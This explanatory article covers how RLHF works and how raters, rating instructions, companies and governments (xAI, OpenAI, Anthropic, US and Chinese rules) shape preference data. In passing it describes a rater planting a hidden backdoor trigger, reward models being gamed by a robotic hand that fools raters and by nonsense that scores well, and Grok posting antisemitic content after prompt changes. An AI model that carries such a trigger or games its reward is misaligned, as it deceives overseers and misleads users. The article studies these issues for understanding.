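# Training AI on human feedback: how rater incentives, commercial incentives and political agendas shape the data

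## How human feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text a small piece at a time, and RLHF makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that people rated highly. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a fair answer to a disputed political question. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and it has since become a standard step in building chatbots. Because the training data consists of opinions, it depends on who gives them, which instructions those people follow, and what they gain by giving one opinion rather than another.

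### The stages of training

A developer begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. For example, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. This was a sensible prediction of what might follow such a request on a web page. The later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant, are called post-training.

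The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it. Raters, people paid to write or judge model answers, first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, raters then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each. Each ranking was split into preference comparisons, which record that a person judged one of two answers to the same prompt to be better. A ranking of four answers yields 6 comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score.

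Raters take no part in the last step. The language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, many of them repeatedly, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, without a restraint, language models often end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the trained model moves away from the model it started as, and OpenAI set its weight, written β, at 0.02.

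Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning run used less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. A fairly small amount of human judgement therefore had a large effect on how the model behaved. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers, so the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats RLHF as a continuing process rather than a single run.

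### Forty raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. To screen candidates, researchers compared their flagging of sensitive text and ranking of answers with the researchers' own, and scored their written replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. The soft cutoffs were about 75% agreement and a score of 6. Researchers also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, because the law did not let OpenAI hire by demographic group.

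The raters who passed OpenAI's screening agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. Casper and colleagues reasonably see a clear selection effect in hiring people for their agreement with researchers, but the screening does not seem to have made this team unusually uniform. A second group from the same vendors, whom OpenAI did not screen, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Agreement was lower in the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the researchers' choices matched those of hired raters only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Guessing would have given 25%.

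To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge each comparison in most cases. This left no record of where contractors would have disagreed, and the reward model was trained to treat one person's verdict as the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of these contractors, the researchers who instructed them and the customers who supplied the prompts, and they do not claim that these are the right people to ask.

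### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model is the formula that turns the share of people preferring one answer into a difference between two scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(a rater prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the probability that the rater prefers A by the probability that the rater prefers B gives exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. If 7 of 10 raters prefer A, the gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and 9 out of 10 gives ln 9, about 2.2. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the gap. Developers seldom have ten votes on one pair, so the reward model estimates the gap by pooling single votes on many similar pairs.

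The formula doesn't account for how strongly raters feel. Seven raters who mildly prefer A and three who find it offensive produce the same score difference of 0.85 as seven who love A and three who barely mind it. Casper and colleagues give an example in which answers of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth nothing. The rater picks A in 60% of comparisons, so A scores higher by ln(6/4), or about 0.4, even though the value the rater sees in B averages 4.

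Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then has a known ideal solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

trained probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and A scores 0.85 higher than B. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 7/3 times as often as B, which matches the raters' 70 to 30 split. With β = 0.1, the ratio becomes 7/3 to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1, so a modest majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers. Errors in the ratings can grow in the same way. OpenAI's β of 0.02 was even lower, though a training run of finite length only approximates the result the formula gives.

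The starting probability matters just as much. An answer that the starting model never gives has probability zero, and no reward can raise it. Habits from pretraining can therefore survive later training on human ratings, so a political slant in a finished model is not by itself evidence that the raters caused it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula that gives the best model for a given reward, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model. The reward equals β × ln(trained probability / starting probability) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term, which would take a great deal of computation, drops out. This gives a prediction of how often raters prefer one answer to another,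 written entirely in probabilities that the language model supplies. The developer adjusts the model until those predictions fit the recorded comparisons, without reinforcement learning. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as the older procedure or better. It changes little about who judges and why. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) extends almost all of its analysis of the raters' role to any method that trains on human preference data, including DPO.

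### Who takes part, and what each wants

This mathematics treats a judgement as evidence about the quality of an answer, but the people who produce, buy and use the judgements have other concerns. The owner of an AI company wants a financial return and a good reputation, and may also want the model to promote certain views. The developers, the staff who build the model, want it to do well in tests and come out on time. They also write the rating instructions, which tell raters what counts as a good answer.

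Developers usually get their raters through a labelling vendor, which wants large contracts from well-known customers. Lambert, describing the trade from the buyer's side in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and provides weekly deliveries for around six weeks. Lambert also reports that much of the early data is discarded, and that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Raters who are paid per item earn more by working faster, and their employer cannot see how carefully they read, which economists call the problem of hidden effort. Some raters will also have their own views about what a chatbot should say.

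Users want help, and many also like being agreed with. A business that offers them the model may have a different goal. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. Governments want developers to obey the law, and some officials also care how a model talks about politics. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that apply to Anthropic.

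### Error, bias and steering

A rater's judgement can be wrong by accident, wrong in a consistent direction, or wrong on purpose. Casper and colleagues distinguished these problems in their 2023 catalogue of the method's weaknesses, which is still useful even where its evidence has aged. They sorted problems by stage (the feedback, the reward model, the trained model) and by whether better practice could address them or only a different method could. They judged that better practice could address careless mistakes, prejudiced raters and saboteurs. Each needs a different remedy, though, so a developer who mistakes one problem for another will choose the wrong remedy.

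Accidental errors, such as misreading an answer or choosing arbitrarily between two near-identical texts, don't consistently favor one kind of answer, so a reward model can still learn from a large dataset that contains many of them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing a growing share of the training labels with random ones. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer, the score was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random and 75.7% with half. It fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when every label was random. Collecting more comparisons, or having several raters judge each one, reduces the effect of random errors.

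More data does not correct a bias that raters share, because it only measures the bias more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which raters would split evenly between two answers, but a common influence raises the share preferring one of them to 53%. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.12 between the answers where there should be none. Casper and colleagues describe a real case in which raters judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on screen. Dismissing careless raters would not have helped, since the careful ones saw the same images. OpenAI's researchers had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that this made InstructGPT hedge on simple questions. In such cases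 the developer has to change the instructions, the interface or the mix of raters.

Deliberate steering means shaping the judgements to get a particular model. Developers do it openly whenever they write instructions or choose raters. They can hardly avoid it, so the dispute is over who decides and who gets to see the decision. Raters can do it covertly through strategic misreporting, which means giving a judgement they do not hold to move the model towards their own preference. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who rewards harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, which would plant a hidden trigger, though in 2023 they thought it unclear how feasible this was. Attention checks are little use against a saboteur who reads every answer closely. Developers need ways of combining judgements that do not reward lying if they are to limit steering by raters. Outsiders need disclosure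 to guard against steering by the developer.

The three are hard to tell apart in real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are noise. But a label that a statistical method flags as noise may be a rater's mistake or a minority's honest preference. OpenAI's screened and trained raters differed on more than a quarter of their judgements, so a good part of that 39% is probably real disagreement. Casper and colleagues count such disagreement among the problems that better practice cannot fix, because one reward function cannot represent people who want different things and will favour the majority where they differ.

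### What has changed by 2026

Human raters now supply a smaller part of the training signal. InstructGPT learned from roughly 13,000 written examples, while *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the figure for many modern systems in the millions, including some written by machines. For mathematics and code, developers often replace human opinions with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code, and use the result as the reward.

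Where no such check exists, another model can judge the answers, guided by principles that people wrote. One version uses a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a judging model assesses the answer on each criterion and a formula combines the results into one number, so training depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that feedback from models may carry over the judging model's biases. Human choices still shape the training, but indirectly, through the wording of the principles and whatever trained the judge. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, collects no new human labels, takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, and gets every reward from a reward model that someone else had already released.

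People are still part of the process. Anthropic uses a written constitution to guide its models' post-training, but it still engages workers through outside platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and test whether they can make a model misbehave. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that preference data is central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. A program can check a proof but not whether a political answer, such as one about abortion or immigration, is fair, so someone has to judge that, either directly or through a written principle.

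The leading companies do not disclose how much of that judgement comes from people. Lambert, who has commissioned such data himself, writes that the balance between human and machine feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid releasing the data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) mentions preference data in only half a sentence, and the company's system card does not give the number of workers it used or comparisons they made. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls the link between the data and a model's behaviour largely unaudited. Evidence of how raters shaped a current leading model therefore has to come from older accounts such as InstructGPT's, public datasets, company disclosures, and tests on the finished model.

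## Writing the rating instructions: what owners, developers and governments ask for

Rating instructions are among the least published parts of the process. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks and from the general principles companies choose to release. Many of the instructions are uncontroversial, such as telling raters to prefer the answer that does what the user asked. But developers also have to tell raters what makes a good answer to political questions on which the public disagrees, and company owners and governments both try to influence these instructions.

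### How a sentence becomes a pattern in the labels

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Answer A sets out the arguments on each side, and answer B concludes that the government should not raise it. Of 100 raters, 30 firmly prefer A, 30 firmly prefer B, and 40 see little difference between them. Without guidance on ties, the 40 split evenly and the two answers get equal scores. The developer then adds a sentence to the instructions telling raters that when two answers are equally good, they should choose the one that reaches a conclusion. The 40 follow this instruction, and B wins by 70 to 30 even though every rater has been honest and careful. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning turned the same split into near-unanimity.

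An instruction can also favour one side by making raters check the other more closely. Suppose 20% of left-leaning answers and 20% of right-leaning answers contain a misleading claim, and a careful rater normally notices half of these. Raters then mark down 10% of the answers on each side. If the developer tells them to watch for left-wing ideology, they might notice 90% of the misleading claims in left-leaning answers and still only half of those in right-leaning ones. They would then mark down 18% of left-leaning answers and 10% of right-leaning ones. An auditor who checked those marks one by one would find that each was correct.

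The usual quality checks don't detect a political slant in the instructions, and they may reinforce it. Many employers mix in golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer, to test whether raters are careful. The developer writes those answers from the same instructions, so a rater who ignores a slanted rule fails the test. Agreement between raters also rises when they all apply the same rule, whether or not it is slanted.

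The comparisons don't record which sentence of the instructions decided them, so the reward model has to infer what the winning answers had in common. It may generalize too broadly, which would explain InstructGPT's tendency to hedge. The raters don't have to be human. CBS News describes developers writing detailed manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems then use to evaluate answers. An AI judge applies the sentence to every answer it scores, and using one removes the human raters who might complain to a journalist.

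Leaving politics out of the instructions doesn't produce neutral labels either, because raters then fall back on their own views. Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, make this point in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a submission to a US regulator. They argue that nobody can complete post-training without making choices. They also quote the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who expect even a representative group of raters to reproduce the norms and biases of their society at that moment.

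### Four ways to handle a contested question

A developer can ask raters to reward answers that take a position. Users then get a definite reply, and raters can check it easily because they need only look at the conclusion. People who want a conservative or a socialist assistant could choose one, provided they know what they are choosing. But a single company's opinion reaches everyone who uses its model, including those who took it for a neutral reference work.

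Asking for both sides leaves the conclusion to the user, which works well when people disagree about values but badly when one side is false. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted that it was sceptical that around six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, calls this unfounded denialism. Raters told to reward balance without exception would give such an answer a good mark. Balance is also hard to rate, because the rater has to know which views deserve a place and whether the answer gives the best arguments for each.

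Declining to answer limits the model's influence, and it is the easiest rule to write and check. But it leaves the user without an answer, and choosing which topics to decline is itself political. Whoever decides that a model may discuss tax cuts but not abortion is judging which subjects are respectable.

Following expert consensus lets raters check an answer against something other than their own opinions, and it guards against false balance. But it settles only factual questions. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but they can't settle by expertise how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. Experts are also sometimes wrong, and political opponents often disagree about who the experts are.

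The sensible compromise is to follow the evidence on facts and present several views on values. People then mostly argue about which questions are factual and which are about values. President Trump, for instance, included unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas he objected to in his 2025 order on "woke AI", while many social scientists study both empirically. Raters need to know whether to check answers about these topics for accuracy or for balance, and whoever writes that instruction settles much of the dispute.

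### What xAI told its tutors

xAI calls its raters tutors. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents that the company used to train them. According to CBS News, the documents told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". They also said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and that it should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. The technology site Built In, in Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, adds from the same reporting that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. The documents also warned tutors against "social phobias" such as racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia.

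Several of these instructions could have come from any developer, and the rules against false balance and imposing opinions are reasonable. The instruction to look for "woke ideology" is different because it directs attention to the errors of one political side, as in the example of raters who catch 90% of the misleading claims on the left and half of those on the right. It probably also affects how tutors apply the other rules. When they have to decide whether one side of a debate has no merit, it gives them a strong hint that this will usually be the progressive side.

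These accounts show what xAI asked for at one time and are good evidence of what it intended, but they are rather weak evidence of the instructions' effect. They don't show how many comparisons tutors made under these instructions, how often the political rules decided the result, or how much of the data went into a released model.

In June 2025 Musk openly asked users of X, his social network, to post "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke exposure isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. CBS News notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether it used the replies or how it would have checked them. If xAI had trained Grok on the replies without checking them, the users who replied would have introduced the errors, and better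 tutor instructions would not have kept them out.

### The system prompt and the Grok episode of July 2025

People can easily confuse rating instructions with the system prompt, the text that a developer gives the finished model ahead of the user's message. Changing the system prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters, and takes effect at once.

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about the result. The same day, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline for a time, and on 9 July replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, whose release it had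 already planned.

The timing suggests that the new lines mattered. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. But the same sentence can affect different models differently, and Mahadevan also noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X. Musk attributed the episode to Grok being too compliant with users and too eager to please, which concerns the model's training at least as much as its prompt. The episode doesn't show what the tutors' labels contributed, so it doesn't prove that the February documents had worked or that they had gone wrong.

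Outsiders find it much easier to catch a bad prompt than a bad rating instruction. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, and its displayed reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Trump. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague for making the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Users noticed both problems quickly, but they can't ask a model to repeat a rating instruction that only its raters saw. Such an instruction affects the model through thousands of separate judgements, and the effect remains in the model after someone rewrites the instruction.

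Outsiders also have difficulty telling the two methods apart, because a company may use both at once. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* cites a New York Times finding that, after xAI's interventions, Grok's answers on money and government tended to move to the right, while its answers on social questions often stayed on the left.

### The rules that other developers publish

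OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said publicly how they want their models to handle politics. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. When OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended to use it as guidance for the researchers and data labellers who produce RLHF data, which makes it the closest thing to public rating instructions from a leading developer. Under the February 2025 version, models should by default take an objective point of view and fairly describe the significant positions on a disputed question. They should also not pursue an agenda of their own. Balance isn't required on every question. For example, models should say plainly that slavery was wrong.

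Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude compares the model's position to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people of every political persuasion. Claude should use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on the most heated issues to itself, but it should still state what the evidence shows when it is clear. Meta has published less, but when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

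In their written guidelines, OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen nearly the same compromise, which is to rely on evidence for questions of fact and present several views on questions of values. The wording leaves most of the hard decisions open. A rater told that answers should describe significant views fairly still has to know whether a view held by 15% of voters is significant. Staff answer such questions in examples and internal guidance that the public seldom sees. Asking members of the public to draft the principles would change who decides, but someone would still have to turn those principles into instructions.

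### What the US government asks of its suppliers

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to procure only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". ETO's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary from a Georgetown University project that tracks AI rules, explains that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. The rule would therefore cover a written instruction to favour one side, but it would not seem to cover a slant that comes from raters' own opinions.

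The order does not regulate the models that companies sell to buyers outside the federal government. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes its statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The order justifies its purchasing rules on the grounds that the government is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

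The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set out the details in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put the two principles into their contracting policies and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for federal contractors, every vendor must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a model card (a short public description of a model and its tests) or system card, resources for users and a way to give feedback. Agencies that want more may ask about pretraining and post-training and, according to Lawfare, about system prompts, safety filters, bias evaluations and any changes made to satisfy state or foreign rules. OMB advised agencies against demands that would force vendors to reveal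 model weights.

Under the guidance, agencies should mark which requirements are material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Agencies also have to amend existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, and the guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB renews it. Agencies have begun to carry it out. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave the department's contracting officers their instructions on 8 May 2026.

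A request for information about post-training could cover the rating instructions, since they are a central part of that process. But the guidance only permits agencies to ask, and a company could probably satisfy many agencies with a general description.

### The FTC's theory of hidden objectives

Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, mainly targeted state regulation of AI, but it also brought the argument about accuracy into the private market. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, recounts that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and that the order was an attempt to achieve the same goal by other means. The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".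 Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, notes that the agency missed the deadline by almost four months.

On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, the FTC published a draft called *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the usual test, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material.

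Applying this test, the FTC argues that AI companies have promised, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems give the best answer the technology reasonably allows. It says consumers believe these promises and so expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. The FTC cites, according to the law firm Steptoe, one developer's finding that people accept AI outputs without further checks more than 90% of the time. On the FTC's reasoning, a company misleads consumers if it deliberately steers answers towards another objective without telling them. Spencer Fane, another law firm, reports that the FTC considers this material because consumers may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised and may rely on answers that are worse by design.

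Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC doesn't treat hallucinations, false statements caused by a model's technical limits, as deception in themselves, though a company could still be liable for misleading people about how often they occur. The FTC also accepts that developers balance accuracy against aims such as brevity and clarity, and that some users want fiction. Its example of a violation is a company "training a model surreptitiously" to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices. According to Steptoe, the FTC lists public pressure over politically sensitive outputs among the possible motives for steering. A developer might well respond to that pressure by having its model decline certain questions.

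A developer can avoid liability by disclosing its aims in a prominent and persistent notice. A line in the terms of service may not be enough. Moriarty therefore reads the proposal more narrowly than its political language suggests. He thinks it covers statements about AI models rather than statements by them, which would let a company build a "woke" chatbot as long as it doesn't promise anything different.

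PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that models already give different answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test to separate an honest error from deliberate steering. Rating instructions would be some of the best available evidence, and a document telling raters to favour one side would be strong evidence of intent. The theory would also apply to companies that the present FTC may not have had in mind. The agency's footnotes quote xAI's advertisement for Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and a future commission could compare that claim with the reported instructions to tutors.

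Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act is the FTC's main example of a state law that might force companies to deceive. Arnold & Porter say the original version gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, even if unintended. Colorado has since replaced it with a version that, Moriarty explains, uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for bias. The FTC still objects because a company might be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product and might alter its model's answers to protect itself. The agency argues that complying with state law would not be a defence.

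The claim that federal law overrides such statutes looks weak. In its announcement, the FTC says only that state law is overridden "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme (FTC, 2026). A company can obey both by telling customers that it has adjusted its model to comply with Colorado's law, so the two don't directly conflict. The remaining argument is that the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Moriarty says the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, once called that doctrine incoherent.

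Public comments on the FTC's proposal closed on 31 July 2026. By early September the FTC had not adopted a final version or said when it might, and Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* (2026) still called it a proposal.

### What China requires

Chinese rules cover more of the training process. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content such as calls to overthrow the state. Providers that have people label or rate data must also write clear and specific rules for them, train them, and check samples of their work.

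Three national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 add detail on the security of generative AI services as a whole, the data for pretraining and later training, and data labelling. The labelling standard covers the tools, the rules given to labellers, the labellers themselves and the checking of their results. The standards are formally recommended rather than legally binding, but they show companies what the authorities expect.

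A Chinese developer therefore has to consider the required values when it writes instructions for raters, not just filter out politics at the end. Careful raters then produce the labels that the state wants. American rules mostly apply later in the process, through contracts and advertising.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US Order 14319 and OMB guidance | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Outputs, through contract terms; agencies may also ask about post-training |
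| FTC proposal, not final | Companies marketing AI systems in the United States | The match between what a company promises and what it trained the model to do |
| Colorado's revised law | Companies whose systems affect decisions such as hiring, housing and lending | Discriminatory results, with indirect pressure on training |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services in mainland China | Outputs, training data and labelling rules |
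| China's 2025 labelling standard | Developers of generative AI, as a recommendation | Labelling rules, tools, staff and checks |

### The dispute over the American rules

Supporters of the American rules argue that users can't see when an AI's answers are slanted. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment by the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), notes that people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical help, and concludes that the integrity of these systems is a consumer protection issue. If most people don't check the answers, a company that slants them won't lose customers to its competitors. The purchasing rules have a simpler justification, since a government, like any customer, can specify what it wants to buy. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which want the FTC to withdraw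 its proposal, concede that the purchasing order may well be lawful.

They object to the next step, applying a standard of accuracy to a chatbot's political answers. An agency can't do that without judging what the answers say, which they think the First Amendment's protection of free speech forbids. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. They compare the policy to an agency ordering any newspaper that put ideology ahead of accuracy to change its editorial practice or carry a permanent warning. They add that a later commission could use the same power over what models say about climate science or vaccines.

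R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC that 50 different sets of state rules would be harmful and that Colorado went too far. But it opposes the proposal because a state forcing ideology on a company is legally quite different from a company choosing its own. To enforce the proposal, officials would have to compare each company's stated ideology with its code and outputs, and R Street expects future administrations to abuse that power. TechFreedom, which also opposes the proposal, compares AI services to encyclopedias and cable news, which have also promised fairness and balance without the FTC policing them.

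The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, objects for almost the opposite reason. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, it rejects the idea that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate. It argues that a lending model that underrates one group of borrowers is already inaccurate, and that a developer who fixes it shouldn't have to declare an ideological objective. The objection is good for lending or hiring, where outcomes such as repayment can be checked, but weaker for a chatbot's account of a political dispute.

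It is also unclear whether anyone has been deceived. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect. Moriarty adds that in an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the FTC refused to treat pure silence as deception because the concept would then have almost no limits. The proposal comes close to doing so by treating the mere offer of a chatbot as a promise of neutrality.

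These objections seriously weaken the case for a general duty of accuracy, but they weaken the case for a narrower rule against telling the public one thing and raters another much less. The three groups accept that the FTC may pursue false claims about what a product does, and a company that advertised a politically neutral model while instructing raters to favour one party would be making one. TechFreedom would still reply that neutrality can't be verified. That is often true of a model's answers, but a written instruction to favour a party is much easier to verify.

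The three groups suggest instead requiring companies to disclose facts, such as the system prompt or, once the tests are reliable enough, standard test results. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They think a duty to disclose the prompt might survive in court because the prompt already exists, so the company wouldn't have to invent a statement of its beliefs. The purchasing order also lets vendors comply by disclosing the prompt. But publishing Grok's prompt would not have revealed what xAI told its tutors, and at present a developer can publish its entire system prompt while keeping the more lasting rating instructions private. Those instructions also already exist in writing, so the same legal argument seems to extend to them, although developers would probably object that disclosure would give away trade secrets.

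## Recruiting, paying and checking raters

Rating instructions affect a model only through the raters who apply them. Developers and their suppliers decide whom to hire, what to pay for and how to check the work, and each decision affects the labels. A rater with five minutes per task may ignore good instructions, and a strict check can push a careful rater to give answers they disagree with.

### From crowd workers to professional raters

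Researchers used to get many of their labels from crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people choose small tasks from a list and are paid for each one. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models. Vendors such as Scale AI schedule these workers weeks or months ahead, so developers have to book raters for mathematics or code early. Apart from comparing model responses, developers now mainly pay people to write prompts and work on tasks that are still difficult for the best models.

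Vendors that recruit specialists don't always use their expertise. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* quotes a worker with a PhD whose employer looked for experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them the same tasks as people without postgraduate degrees. It also reports that Google used to encourage raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Raters who don't understand the medicine in an answer can then reward it only for being well written.

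*Ghost Workers* is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organises people who work for Google's parent company and its contractors, produced it with the campaign group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America. They recruited participants through social media and worker networks. The union is campaigning for better pay at one of the vendors, and the report calls for collective bargaining. People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages are poor estimates for American raters as a whole. The sample also includes content moderators and search raters. The workers' descriptions of how vendors pay and check them are more useful, because other workers or the companies could contradict any that were wrong.

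Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Independent contractors earned more, at $20.50, but they have no legal right to the minimum wage or overtime. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them for this time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns an average of about $11.76 an hour over the full 37 hours.

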